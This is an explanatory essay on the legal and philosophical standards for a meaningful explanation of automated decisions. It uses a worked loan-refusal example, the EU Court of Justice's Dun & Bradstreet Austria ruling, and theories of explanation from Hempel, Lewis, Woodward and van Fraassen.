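# What counts as a meaningful explanation of an automated decision, and who should set the standard

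## Automated decisions and the duty to explain them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes with little or no human involvement. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) gives the European legal sense as a decision taken "by technical means without meaningful human involvement". Some systems replace the official or loan officer outright, while others supply a score or a recommendation that a person then acts on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, lists landlords, employers, courts, government agencies, insurers, police and social media platforms among the users of these systems in its guide *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026).

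People who lose out from an automated decision often want to know why, and several laws now oblige the organisation to tell them. Two EU laws require this information to be "meaningful". Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, observes that legal and policy experts disagree about what the word demands, and adds that the debate overlooks how hard it is to explain these systems at all. A bank could give a refused customer a table of statistics or one line about card balances, and call either an explanation.

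The decision subject is the person the system makes a decision about. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, uses the term "data subject". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make the decision, and so owes the explanation. The GDPR's nearest term is "controller".

### From features to a score, and from a score to a decision

Most such systems are built around a model, a mathematical rule that takes in facts about a case and returns a number. Each of these facts is called a feature. In lending, features might include income and the number of missed payments. Developers usually create the rule by running a training procedure on the records of past borrowers, rather than writing it by hand. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions come close to what those borrowers did. The model can then estimate a new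 applicant's risk of default, meaning failure to repay.

That estimate decides nothing until the lender adds a cut-off, a level of risk above which it refuses.

Credit models often do their arithmetic in log-odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a 50% risk gives odds of 1 and an 80% risk gives odds of 4. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio. With *p* for the probability of default:

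log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

On the log-odds scale, a 50% risk is zero, smaller risks are negative and larger ones positive, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Separate influences can be added together on this scale, whereas percentages added together would soon exceed 100. But the same addition can change the percentage a little or a lot, depending on the starting point. Three extra points move one applicant from −8 to −5, raising the risk from 0.03% to 0.7%, and another from −1.5 to 1.5, raising it from 18% to 82%.

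### A refused loan, as an illustration

A hypothetical lender scores default risk in log-odds and refuses anyone who scores above −2, which is a risk of about 12%. It compares applicants with a reference applicant who has a long credit history, low card balances, no missed payments and no recent applications for credit elsewhere. The reference applicant scores −8.

The applicant in the illustration differs from the reference in four features: a short credit history, high card utilisation (the share of the card limit in use), a missed payment, and many recent credit inquiries, which are recorded when lenders check someone's file after an application. The contributions of these features come from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). The reference score and the cut-off are invented to complete the example.

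| | Added to the score | Score so far | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | | −8 | 0.03% |
| Short history together with high utilisation | +4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Missed payment | +3 | −1 | 27% |
| Many recent inquiries | +2.5 | 1.5 | 82% |

The order of the rows is arbitrary. A different order would change the intermediate percentages but not the total. At 1.5, the applicant is 3.5 points above the cut-off, and the lender refuses the loan.

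Unlike the other additions, the first 4 points are added to the score only when a short history and high utilisation are both present. Neither adds anything alone in this model. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it means there is no obvious way to say how much the short history counted, because its effect depends on utilisation.

An explanation of the model alone would leave out part of what produced the decision, because the outcome depends as much on the cut-off as on the score, and the lender sets the cut-off by commercial judgment. A lender that cares only about profit would set it where the expected loss on defaults equals the expected gain on repaid loans. At −2 the odds of repayment are about seven to one, so this cut-off would suit a lender that loses roughly seven times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. A lender with higher margins might set it at −1. Both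 lenders would refuse this applicant, but the same person without the missed payment would score −1.5, and only the second lender would approve the loan.

### Why large models are black boxes

The illustration is easy to follow because its workings fit in a table. Real credit models were once nearly as simple. Lenders have long used scorecards, which add up points for each feature. Douglas gives the example of a decision tree, a model that applies a fixed series of tests to an applicant's income, employment and credit history. A member of staff can trace the path through the tree from the applicant's details to the result and read it out.

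More recently, as Shanklin and colleagues note, lenders have adopted more complex machine-learning models, for which this tracing no longer works. One reason is the number of possible interactions between features. Four features form only six pairs, but fifty form 1,225 pairs and more than a quadrillion groups of two or more, any of which could in principle matter jointly. A neural network also mixes the features at each layer of calculation without keeping a list of their interactions, so the influence of any one feature may be spread across the whole network. An engineer with full access could print out every number in the model and still be unable to tell the applicant why the score was 1.5.

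A model of this kind is a black box, meaning people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot readily follow what happens between them. The essential problem is this difficulty rather than secrecy, though a company may also keep its model secret. The large language models behind today's chatbots are black boxes even to the firms that build them.

Organisations that must explain a black-box model's decision generally use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. Such methods typically feed the model altered versions of the case, record how the output changes, and build a simpler account from the results. Douglas thinks these explanations fall short of what the law needs. In his view, they only approximate the model's reasoning, become less reliable as models get more complex, and can lead people to trust a decision they should have challenged. He concludes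 that fully automated decisions should use only models simple enough for people to understand directly.

That would be a far-reaching consequence of a right to an explanation, since it would determine which models a lender may use at all. Douglas accepts that restricting lenders to readable models would tend to make predictions less accurate, but his article is an opinion piece, and he measures neither the loss of accuracy nor the unreliability of the approximations. His conclusion depends on both. If a readable model predicts default almost as well as a complex one, lenders lose little from the restriction. But if post-hoc accounts are good enough for an applicant to find an error and contest it, the restriction is hard to justify on this ground.

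### Three forms an explanation can take

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the result. For the refused applicant, the list might be: "Missed payment 3; recent inquiries 2.5; short credit history 2; high card utilisation 2." These shares add up to 9.5, the difference in points between the applicant and the reference. The method has split the 4 joint points evenly between history and utilisation. The arithmetic is correct, but the list doesn't show that these two features work only as a pair.

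A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision. In this case, the lender could say, "If your card utilisation had been low, we would have approved the loan." Low utilisation removes the 4 joint points, which brings the score to −2.5 and the risk to about 8%, just inside the cut-off. A long credit history would also have led to approval, as would removing both the missed payment and the inquiries, though removing only one would not have been enough. The lender has to choose which of these explanations to send, and an applicant can pay down a card much faster than build a ten-year credit history.

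Language models have made a third form of explanation common, the self-explanation, in which a model writes an account of its own answer. If the lender had given the file to such a model and asked for a recommendation with reasons, it might have replied, "I recommend refusal because the applicant missed a payment and has recently sought credit many times, which suggests financial strain." This is easier to read than a column of numbers and, unlike the other two forms, gives a reason why the facts should matter. But the model produces this text in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons match whatever led it to recommend refusal. The applicant did miss a payment, but the reply doesn't establish whether that influenced the recommendation.

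### Which laws require an explanation

Where the applicant lives determines what the lender owes. The main provisions are these:

- The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.
- Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of certain high-risk systems, in the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page.
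- The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, entitles applicants to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" when a lender uses automated processing to assess them.
- In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, oblige lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. The official reading is in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator.
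- California will enforce a duty to explain the outcome of significant automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to Min, in *The ADM moment*.

The consumer credit directive is the closest fit in Europe for the loan in the illustration. According to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023), it applies from 20 November 2026 and covers loans below €200 and buy-now-pay-later deals, but not mortgages or credit above €100,000.

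It is less clear whether a refused borrower could rely on Article 86 of the AI Act today. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group that Article 86 covers. The law firm COBALT lists creditworthiness assessment among the postponed uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and the Act as a whole has applied since August 2026, so the article may already apply. But it protects only people affected by high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

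Some new transparency duties do not require organisations to explain individual decisions. Min reports that from 10 December 2026, organisations under Australia's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information in decisions that significantly affect people. A refused applicant could learn from such a policy that a program played a part, but not what in their file counted against them.

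### What an explanation must contain, and who may say so

An explanation standard sets out what an explanation must contain and how to judge whether it is adequate. People often conflate the dispute over what a standard should require with the dispute over who should set it.

The loan example shows why the content of an explanation is disputed. The attribution puts the missed payment first and the counterfactual about card utilisation omits it, yet both are right about the same model. The US rule would accept less detail than either, since the CFPB allows a lender to name a factor without describing how or why it counted. Someone who thinks the applicant deserves more than a list of factors has to say what else the notice should include and how closely it must match the model's actual workings.

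The question of authority is who is entitled to decide, for everyone, what counts as a meaningful explanation. In American lending, several parties have shaped the answer. Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, but it leaves open how lenders choose them. Researchers at Wells Fargo designed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The reasons in a refusal letter can therefore depend on a statute, a regulator's commentary and the lender's own choice of method.

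What counts as a meaningful explanation and who should set the standard are separate questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the other. A legislature may have every right to set the standard and still set a useless one. A bank may design an excellent notice explaining why it refused an application, but its customers may still object that the bank set the standard for defending its own decision.

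The two questions affect each other, as a result from Shanklin and colleagues shows. They built a small model with four yes-or-no features and compared three rival explanations of a single output, using three published tests of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with a particular input. Each test ranked a different explanation as the most faithful, so whoever picks the test influences which explanation passes. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this choice depends on the rules that govern the notice and the purposes it is meant to serve, such as discouraging discrimination or helping applicants correct mistakes, as well as on technical considerations. If they are right, the case for leaving the choice to statisticians is weaker. They offer their framework to auditors and practitioners who have to make the choice, but leave open who has the right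 to make it on behalf of the people who receive the notices.

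## What "meaningful" means in the law

The GDPR doesn't define "meaningful". Articles 13 and 14 require a controller that obtains someone's data to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for the same information at any time. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions. Where it permits them under a contract or with consent, people keep the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. The article doesn't mention explanations. Only Recital 71 does, and recitals are part of the law's preamble, which guides interpretation without creating rights of its own.

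A refused applicant could therefore read the law as requiring the lender to give the reasons for her own refusal, or only to describe how it scores people in general.

### The dispute of 2017

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told a technical audience that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, the best-known reply, published a year later by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision. A credit scorer explains its system in general by listing the kinds of data it uses and saying what the score is for. To explain a specific decision, it would have to tell a person her score, which of her data counted and how much weight each item had. The scorer can give only a general explanation before it makes the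 decision.

Wachter and colleagues then looked for a binding legal basis for explaining specific decisions and found none. Recital 71 lists almost the same safeguards as Article 22 but adds an explanation. They thought this difference was deliberate, because the European Parliament's draft had put the explanation in the article, the Council had suggested the preamble, and the final text followed the Council. In their view, Articles 13 and 14 don't require explanations of specific decisions either, because those duties arise when the controller collects the data, before there is a decision to explain. People can use Article 15 after a decision, but it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future. They concluded that the GDPR gives people a limited "right to be informed" about how the system works in general.

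Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought this argument overlooked the most relevant words. They argued that a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. The information has to be meaningful to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed a functional test, under which information is meaningful if it enables the person to do something, such as contest the decision or work out whether she has a discrimination claim. They accepted that explanations also matter for autonomy. But autonomy gives no measure of how much explanation is enough, and they expected such a vague interest to lose out to a company's concrete interest in its trade secrets.

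They also disputed the distinction between explaining the system and explaining the decision. Most trained models are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output, so anyone with a complete explanation of the model can work out the result for any file. In the loan illustration, the table of additions and the cut-off together explain every applicant's result.

This works well for small models and complete explanations, but a lender is more likely to send a summary. The summary could accurately report which features matter most on average without helping an unusual applicant understand the decision about her. Selbst and Powles answered that such a summary isn't meaningful for that applicant, and that the right belongs to her individually. Their answer is persuasive, but it relies on their reading of "meaningful" and no longer on determinism. It is also less safe to assume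 determinism when a deployer uses a language model, since these models usually generate text partly at random.

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that a right to explanation would be a complete remedy even if it existed, because the law was unclear about what triggers it and because the explanations computer scientists had learned to build might not match what the law means by an explanation.

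### A phone contract at ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on what the phrase means. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had found that her finances were not good enough.

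CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret relieved it of any duty to tell her more. She had received only a score and a statement that D&B had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court in Vienna found this information insufficient, and its decision became final.

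D&B still sent nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused, saying the company had already done enough. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to specify what D&B must hand over. The court also noticed that the information D&B had given CK, including the score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the profiling that reached the phone company had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. D&B therefore did not seem to have explained the assessment that led to the refusal.

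The court appointed an expert to say what CK would need. The expert's list of minimum requirements is the most concrete proposal in the case, and each item corresponds to part of the loan illustration.

| What the expert wanted D&B to disclose | Counterpart in the loan illustration |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | The entries on credit history, card utilisation, missed payments and inquiries |
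| The mathematical formula that produced the score | The reference score of −8 and the rule for adding to it |
| The value CK received for each factor | The additions of 4, 3 and 2.5 points |
| The exact intervals within which different data receive the same value | The range of utilisation that counts as "high" |
| Scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers | The scores of other applicants from the same period |

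The last item was meant to let CK check the rest. Many different formulas can produce the same score, so a company could make one up to fit it. A formula that also has to reproduce other people's scores is much harder to fake. The Advocate General's opinion, which gives a fuller account of the expert's report, puts the number at no fewer than 25 comparable cases, with names. Disclosing them would have exposed those people's personal data.

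In February 2022, the Vienna court asked the court in Luxembourg what makes information "meaningful", whether CK was entitled to enough of it to check its accuracy, and what should happen when the information included a trade secret or other people's data.

### How the Court read the word

The Court of Justice gave its judgment on 27 February 2025. It started with the wording of Article 15, which differs between languages. Every official language version of an EU regulation is equally authentic. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful" ("nuttige", "úteis"). The Romanian version uses "pertinente" (relevant), while the Spanish and Polish words ("significativa", "istotne") put more emphasis on importance. The German "aussagekräftig", like the English "meaningful", can mean that the information is easy to understand or that it has a certain value.

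The judges held that these meanings are complementary, so information has to be useful, relevant, important and intelligible together. This makes the standard harder to meet than any single translation would. For example, a complete printout of a model would fail because a customer couldn't understand it, even though it might be relevant and important. A statement like "We consider your financial circumstances" would also fail, because it is easy to understand but not useful.

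The Court treated "logic" the same way. The Czech version refers to the procedure and the Polish version to the principles, and the Court adopted both. It concluded that a person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile.

The Court also relied on the purpose of the right to this information, which is mainly to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, as Article 22(3) allows. People who can't understand the reasons for a decision can't use those rights properly. Citing Recital 71 in support, the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result.

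The ruling settled most of the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The Court found the right to an explanation in the article they had pointed to, and held that what the explanation must contain depends on what the person needs to do with it. The explanation has to cover the result as well as the system, which Wachter and colleagues had denied. They were partly right about Recital 71, since the Court used it to interpret a binding article and did not treat it as a source of rights. They were also correct that the right is narrow in scope, although an earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA had already held that producing a score can itself count as a solely automated decision.

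The Court next held that answering a request with a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. This counts against the core of the expert's list as a sufficient answer to CK. But the judges also held that the complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

They suggested that in a case like CK's, the national court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, like the lender's sentence about low card utilisation in the loan illustration.

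Deployers should be careful about relying on this suggestion, because the Court left the decision to the Vienna court and offered the method as only one possibility. The method also fits awkwardly with the main definition. The sentence about card utilisation describes neither a procedure nor a principle, and it leaves out the missed payment and the inquiries, which together added more points to the score. An applicant who wanted to dispute the missed payment would not learn from it that the payment had mattered. If the right is meant to let people contest decisions, a single counterfactual will sometimes be inadequate, and a national court would have good grounds to ask for more.

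### Must the person be able to check the explanation?

Before the judges rule, an Advocate General, an independent member of the Court, may propose an answer that doesn't bind them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) proposed much of what the judges later decided, but asked for more on two points.

He wanted the explanation to describe the method, the criteria and their weights. The judgment requires that the person be able to understand which of her data the controller used, but it doesn't mention weights. An explanation that names the relevant data without ranking them might therefore be enough, though it would also have to be consistent with the Court's remark that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it.

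His other, stronger demand was that the information be complete enough for the person to verify that it is accurate, and to check that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. CK's papers would plainly not have met this standard, because nobody could tell from them how a very good score and equal weighting led to a refusal over €10 a month.

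The Vienna court had asked directly whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can use it to determine whether the decision was really based on what the controller told her. The Court of Justice answered that question together with two others. It required a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, but said nothing about the person being able to verify that explanation. The judges cite the Advocate General's opinion at several points where they agree with him, but on this point they neither cite him nor expressly reject his test. A lawyer could therefore still argue for the test before a national court, but could not cite a binding ruling to support it.

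The Court dealt with the contradiction in CK's papers by treating its parts separately. To check that D&B holds correct data about her, she can request the data under the general right of access in Article 15, which also entitles her to the actual credit profile. If that profile differs from the score D&B sent her, D&B has to explain how it reached the actual result.

The words "actually applied" mean that a controller breaches the GDPR if it explains a decision by describing a procedure it didn't use, but the recipient may have no way of knowing. CK realised something was wrong only because D&B's answer was so inconsistent with the refusal. If the company had sent her a low score with three plausible but false reasons, she would have had no such inconsistency to point to. She could have complained to the data protection authority, which can demand information from the company, but she would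 first have had to suspect something.

The two positions differ less in practice than their wording suggests, because Richard de la Tour did not want to give CK the tools for a full check. He thought that controllers need not disclose algorithms because most people couldn't understand them. Yet the court's expert had reported that only the formula, with the values fed into it, would let CK understand her profile. Without it, a customer can notice that an explanation contradicts itself but can't establish that the stated criteria caused the result. Richard de la Tour conceded that the information might sometimes be insufficient for verification, in which case he would have sent the missing part to an authority or a court.

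His test and the Court's answer still differ when an explanation is true and readable but the recipient can't check it. Under his test, the explanation would be deficient and the controller would have to add to it, while under the Court's answer it appears to be enough.

### Who decides what stays secret

D&B's main defence was that the information was a trade secret. Austria's data protection act generally excluded the right of access when access would compromise a business or trade secret, so in practice the company could make that claim and send nothing.

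The Court of Justice held that the GDPR precludes a rule of this kind. Data protection isn't an absolute right, and trade secrets and other people's data count against disclosure. But someone has to weigh these interests in each case, and a member state can't fix the result in advance. A controller that considers the information protected must now hand it to the data protection authority or the court. That body decides how much the person gets to see, which may be all or part of it. Under Recital 63, the outcome should not be a refusal of all information.

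This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company that benefits from it. It also lets someone other than the company compare the explanation with the model. The drawback, which the Vienna court had foreseen, is that CK might have to rely on material that only a judge has read to contest a decision. The procedure also starts only when a controller claims protection, so a company that sends a short, friendly but inaccurate explanation without mentioning a trade secret doesn't trigger it.

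The Advocate General expected few real conflicts. If explanations need not include algorithms, they will seldom reveal anything a competitor could use.

### How authorities and courts have used the judgment

On 11 March 2025, within two weeks of the ruling, the Austrian data protection authority sent a circular about it to the trade body that represents credit agencies (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Later that year, the Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to another agency, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports. The court required more detail than companies had usually given, and held that trade secrets can't override the right to information unless a court has weighed the competing interests.

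A German ruling also favoured detail. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026), an administrative court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to give a consumer an individual account of the factors behind a score of 85.96%. A general description of SCHUFA's scoring would not have been enough.

The same article reports an apparently contrary decision. An Austrian consumer had asked a credit bureau for the statistical criteria behind his score. He argued that they were his personal data because the bureau had linked them to him through his age and place of residence. The Federal Administrative Court agreed in November 2025 and gave the bureau four weeks to disclose the criteria. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling. It held that the score is personal data, but that general economic statistics don't become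 personal data just because a bureau used them to calculate someone's score.

The judges expressly left open whether the bureau might have to disclose the same figures as part of the "logic involved", because other proceedings were dealing with that question. The ruling therefore doesn't contradict the Court of Justice, but together the two decisions leave a gap. The Court of Justice said people who want to check the data behind a decision should use the general right of access, and the Austrian court has now held that this right doesn't cover the statistics. Suppose an applicant's own data are all correct, but a bureau marks him down because it has the wrong default rate for his district. He can find the error only if "logic involved" includes that rate, and neither court has decided that it does.

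### Other laws, other words

Other laws use similar language, but the differences affect what a person can ask for. In the EU, the AI Act requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful", and the consumer credit directive requires them to be "clear and comprehensible". Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires a "meaningful explanation" of how and why the department reached its decision. South Korea's AI Basic Act states as a principle that affected people should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation.

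| Provision | What the explanation covers | Which decisions | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Weighing against trade secrets and other people's data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision | Based on the output of listed high-risk systems, with legal or similarly significant effects | Applies only where no other EU law gives the right |
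| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | The credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Consumer credit, where the assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The consumer has to ask |
| Canada's directive | The system's role, the data, the criteria, the output, and a justification with the principal factors | Administrative decisions by federal departments | Detail depends on the system's impact level |
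| Korea's AI Basic Act | The main criteria and principles behind the AI's result | Uses of AI that significantly affect a person's life, safety or basic rights | What is technically and reasonably possible |

The AI Act and the credit directive cover decisions that the GDPR misses. If a loan officer reads a model's recommendation, thinks about it and refuses the loan, the decision may no longer be "solely" automated, and Article 15(1)(h) may not apply. Article 86 requires only a decision based on the system's output, and the directive only an assessment that involves automated processing. Article 86 also requires an explanation of how large a part the system played, which the GDPR doesn't mention. An applicant who learns that a person overrode a favourable score will contest the refusal differently from one who learns that nobody reviewed the decision.

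However, the explanation may be less detailed, because a deployer could describe the system's role and the "main elements" of a decision without setting out the procedure the model applied to the applicant's data. The credit directive is stronger on this point because it covers the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. It also makes the explanation part of a right to human intervention, which includes asking the lender to review the decision.

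Canada's directive is the most specific of the five, and the only one to require a justification. Besides explaining how the system works, the department must give reasons for the decision itself and the options for challenging it. This requirement suits a government department, which needs legal authority for its decisions, better than a phone company, which is generally free to choose its customers. The directive does not help people refused by private lenders.

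The Korean act requires an explanation only as far as one is technically and reasonably possible, so a company whose model nobody can interpret may have to explain less than a company with a simple one. The Court of Justice refused to make this allowance, so in the EU, complexity does not reduce the duty. Selbst and Powles had already concluded in 2017 that if a technology can't provide what the law requires, a company can't lawfully use it as it stands. The Korean wording is easier to comply with, but it gives companies less reason to choose models they can explain.

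### What applies in December 2026

Canada's directive has bound federal departments since 2019. The Korean act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to fine companies for at least a year. In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) applies as the Court of Justice interpreted it, and Article 22 still has its original wording.

Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The package would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which controllers may take solely automated decisions, and clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on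 Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and that negotiations with the Parliament come next.

None of this is law yet, but Article 15(1)(h) defines the decisions it covers by reference to Article 22, so if the negotiators change the scope of Article 22, they also change who can use Article 15(1)(h) to get an explanation. The proposal has also raised concerns about the right of access more generally. In November 2026, Turki reported on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as employees.

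Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) records that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment left it unclear whether Article 86 of the Act applies yet, though the article's wording gives some support to the view that it does. Article 86 protects people affected by high-risk systems "listed in Annex III" of the Act, and that list exists even though the classification rules don't yet apply.

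How courts read Article 86 matters little to a refused borrower. The article applies only where no other EU law provides the right to an explanation, and the consumer credit directive now does, at least in countries that have written the directive into national law. A job applicant has less protection. If a recruiter rejects her after seriously considering an AI system's recommendation, the decision isn't solely automated, and the credit directive doesn't cover jobs. Until December 2027, her claim to an explanation under these EU laws may depend on which reading of Article 86 a court prefers.

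## What kind of answer counts as an explanation

A court that orders a lender to explain a refusal needs a way to tell whether the lender's reply explains the decision or only states true things about it. Philosophers of science have debated this difference since the 1940s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they mostly study explanations of why things happen, not other kinds, such as explanations of how to bake a pie.

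The refused applicant in the loan illustration could receive plenty of accurate material without getting an explanation in this sense. "Your score was 1.5" is information. A copy of her credit file is a description of her credit history, but it doesn't give the reason for the refusal. A prediction can also be accurate without explaining anything. If another bank had refused her last week, anyone who knew that could have predicted this refusal, since both lenders read the same file, but the first refusal wouldn't have caused the second. Understanding is a state of the person who receives the explanation, so a letter can contain a correct explanation that its reader doesn't understand.

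Four philosophical accounts try to say what makes true information explanatory. They disagree, and each would have the lender send a different letter.

### Hempel: a deduction from a law

Carl Hempel thought that to explain an event is to deduce that it occurred from true statements. These statements must include at least one law of nature without which the deduction would fail.

The loan illustration comes close to this. Let *H* stand for a short history, *U* for high utilisation, *M* for a missed payment and *Q* for many recent inquiries, each equal to 1 if it is present and 0 if not:

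score = −8 + 4(*H* × *U*) + 3*M* + 2.5*Q*

All four letters equal 1 for this applicant, so her score is 1.5, above the cut-off of −2, and the refusal follows. Hempel held that a deduction like this gives understanding because it shows the event was to be expected. The court's expert in the Austrian credit case wanted something close to this for CK.

The formula isn't a law of nature, though. Hempel contrasted laws, such as that gases expand when heated under constant pressure, with statements that just happen to be true, such as that every member of a certain school board is bald. A scoring rule fits neither category, because it isn't a coincidence but the lender can replace it next month.

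A more serious problem is that the deduction also works in reverse. From the formula, the score of 1.5 and the other three features, a clerk can deduce that the applicant missed a payment. The premises are all true and the deduction needs the rule, yet her score doesn't explain why she missed the payment. Philosophers usually illustrate this objection with a flagpole. Someone can calculate its height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

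Hempel allowed an explanation to make an event highly probable rather than certain. This is a problem when a lender relies on a language model whose recommendations vary from run to run. If the model recommends refusal in three runs out of ten on the same file, a refusal is improbable, so it has no explanation on Hempel's account.

### Lewis: information about causes

Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, dropped the requirement for a deduction and argued that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash might be caused by an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, each of which has causes of its own. The causal history of the refusal includes the missed payment, whatever led the applicant to miss it, the past borrowers whose records trained the model, and the manager who set the cut-off. People who disagree about "the" cause are usually picking out different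 parts of this history for different purposes.

On this account, even "our system rated you a high risk" gives a little explanatory information, because it rules out the possibility that the lender refused the application over a lost form. Lewis makes the same point about a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which at least rules out the possibility that someone secretly gave the patient a different drug. Lewis would rather judge how good an explanation is than argue about whether it counts as one. But a law that requires a meaningful explanation has to set a minimum standard, and his account doesn't supply one.

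Lewis's account helps identify what can go wrong with an explanation. The information may be false, too thin, already known to the recipient, about the wrong part of the decision's history, or too jumbled to use. It may be true only by luck, as when a lender guesses at a reason and happens to be right. Lewis also counts negative information as explanatory. "Your nationality played no part" names no cause of the refusal, but an applicant who suspects discrimination may care about that sentence more than any other.

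He also deals better with chance. If a language model's recommendation varies at random, the lender can still describe the causes that led up to the refusal, but it can't explain why this run ended in refusal rather than approval, because the same causes could have led to an approval.

### Woodward: what would have happened otherwise

Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) argues that an explanation has to give causal information that answers a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The formula for the electric field around a charged wire explains the field because it shows how the field would change with the charge or the distance, and that it would be the same whether the wire was copper or iron. A formula in an explanation needn't be a law of nature. It only has to keep holding when someone changes the conditions it mentions,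 as the lender's scoring rule does when someone changes the file.

The changes have to be what Woodward calls interventions. An intervention on one factor is the only source of the change in that factor, affects the outcome only through it, and is uncorrelated with the outcome's other causes. Editing the utilisation figure in the file and rescoring the file would qualify, but an inheritance that let the applicant clear her card wouldn't, because she might also stop applying for credit elsewhere, which would change a second feature.

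This condition rules out misleading predictors. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm, so the reading doesn't explain the storm. Similarly, reversing the other bank's refusal would leave this applicant's score at 1.5. The condition also rules out the backwards deduction, because editing her score wouldn't create or remove a missed payment.

Woodward (2000) adds that the manipulation only has to make sense in principle. The applicant's lack of a ten-year credit history belongs in the explanation because a long history would have brought approval, even though nobody can give the applicant one now.

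### Van Fraassen: an answer to a particular question

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He identifies the question by its topic, contrast-class and relevance relation.

The topic is the fact in question, here that the lender refused the loan. The contrast-class is the set of alternatives the person asking has in mind, including the topic itself. The relevance relation determines what sort of reason she is asking for. If someone asks why blood circulates, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are both good answers, but to different requests. A direct answer has the form "this, in contrast to the alternatives, because *A*", where *A* is true and relevant in the requested sense.

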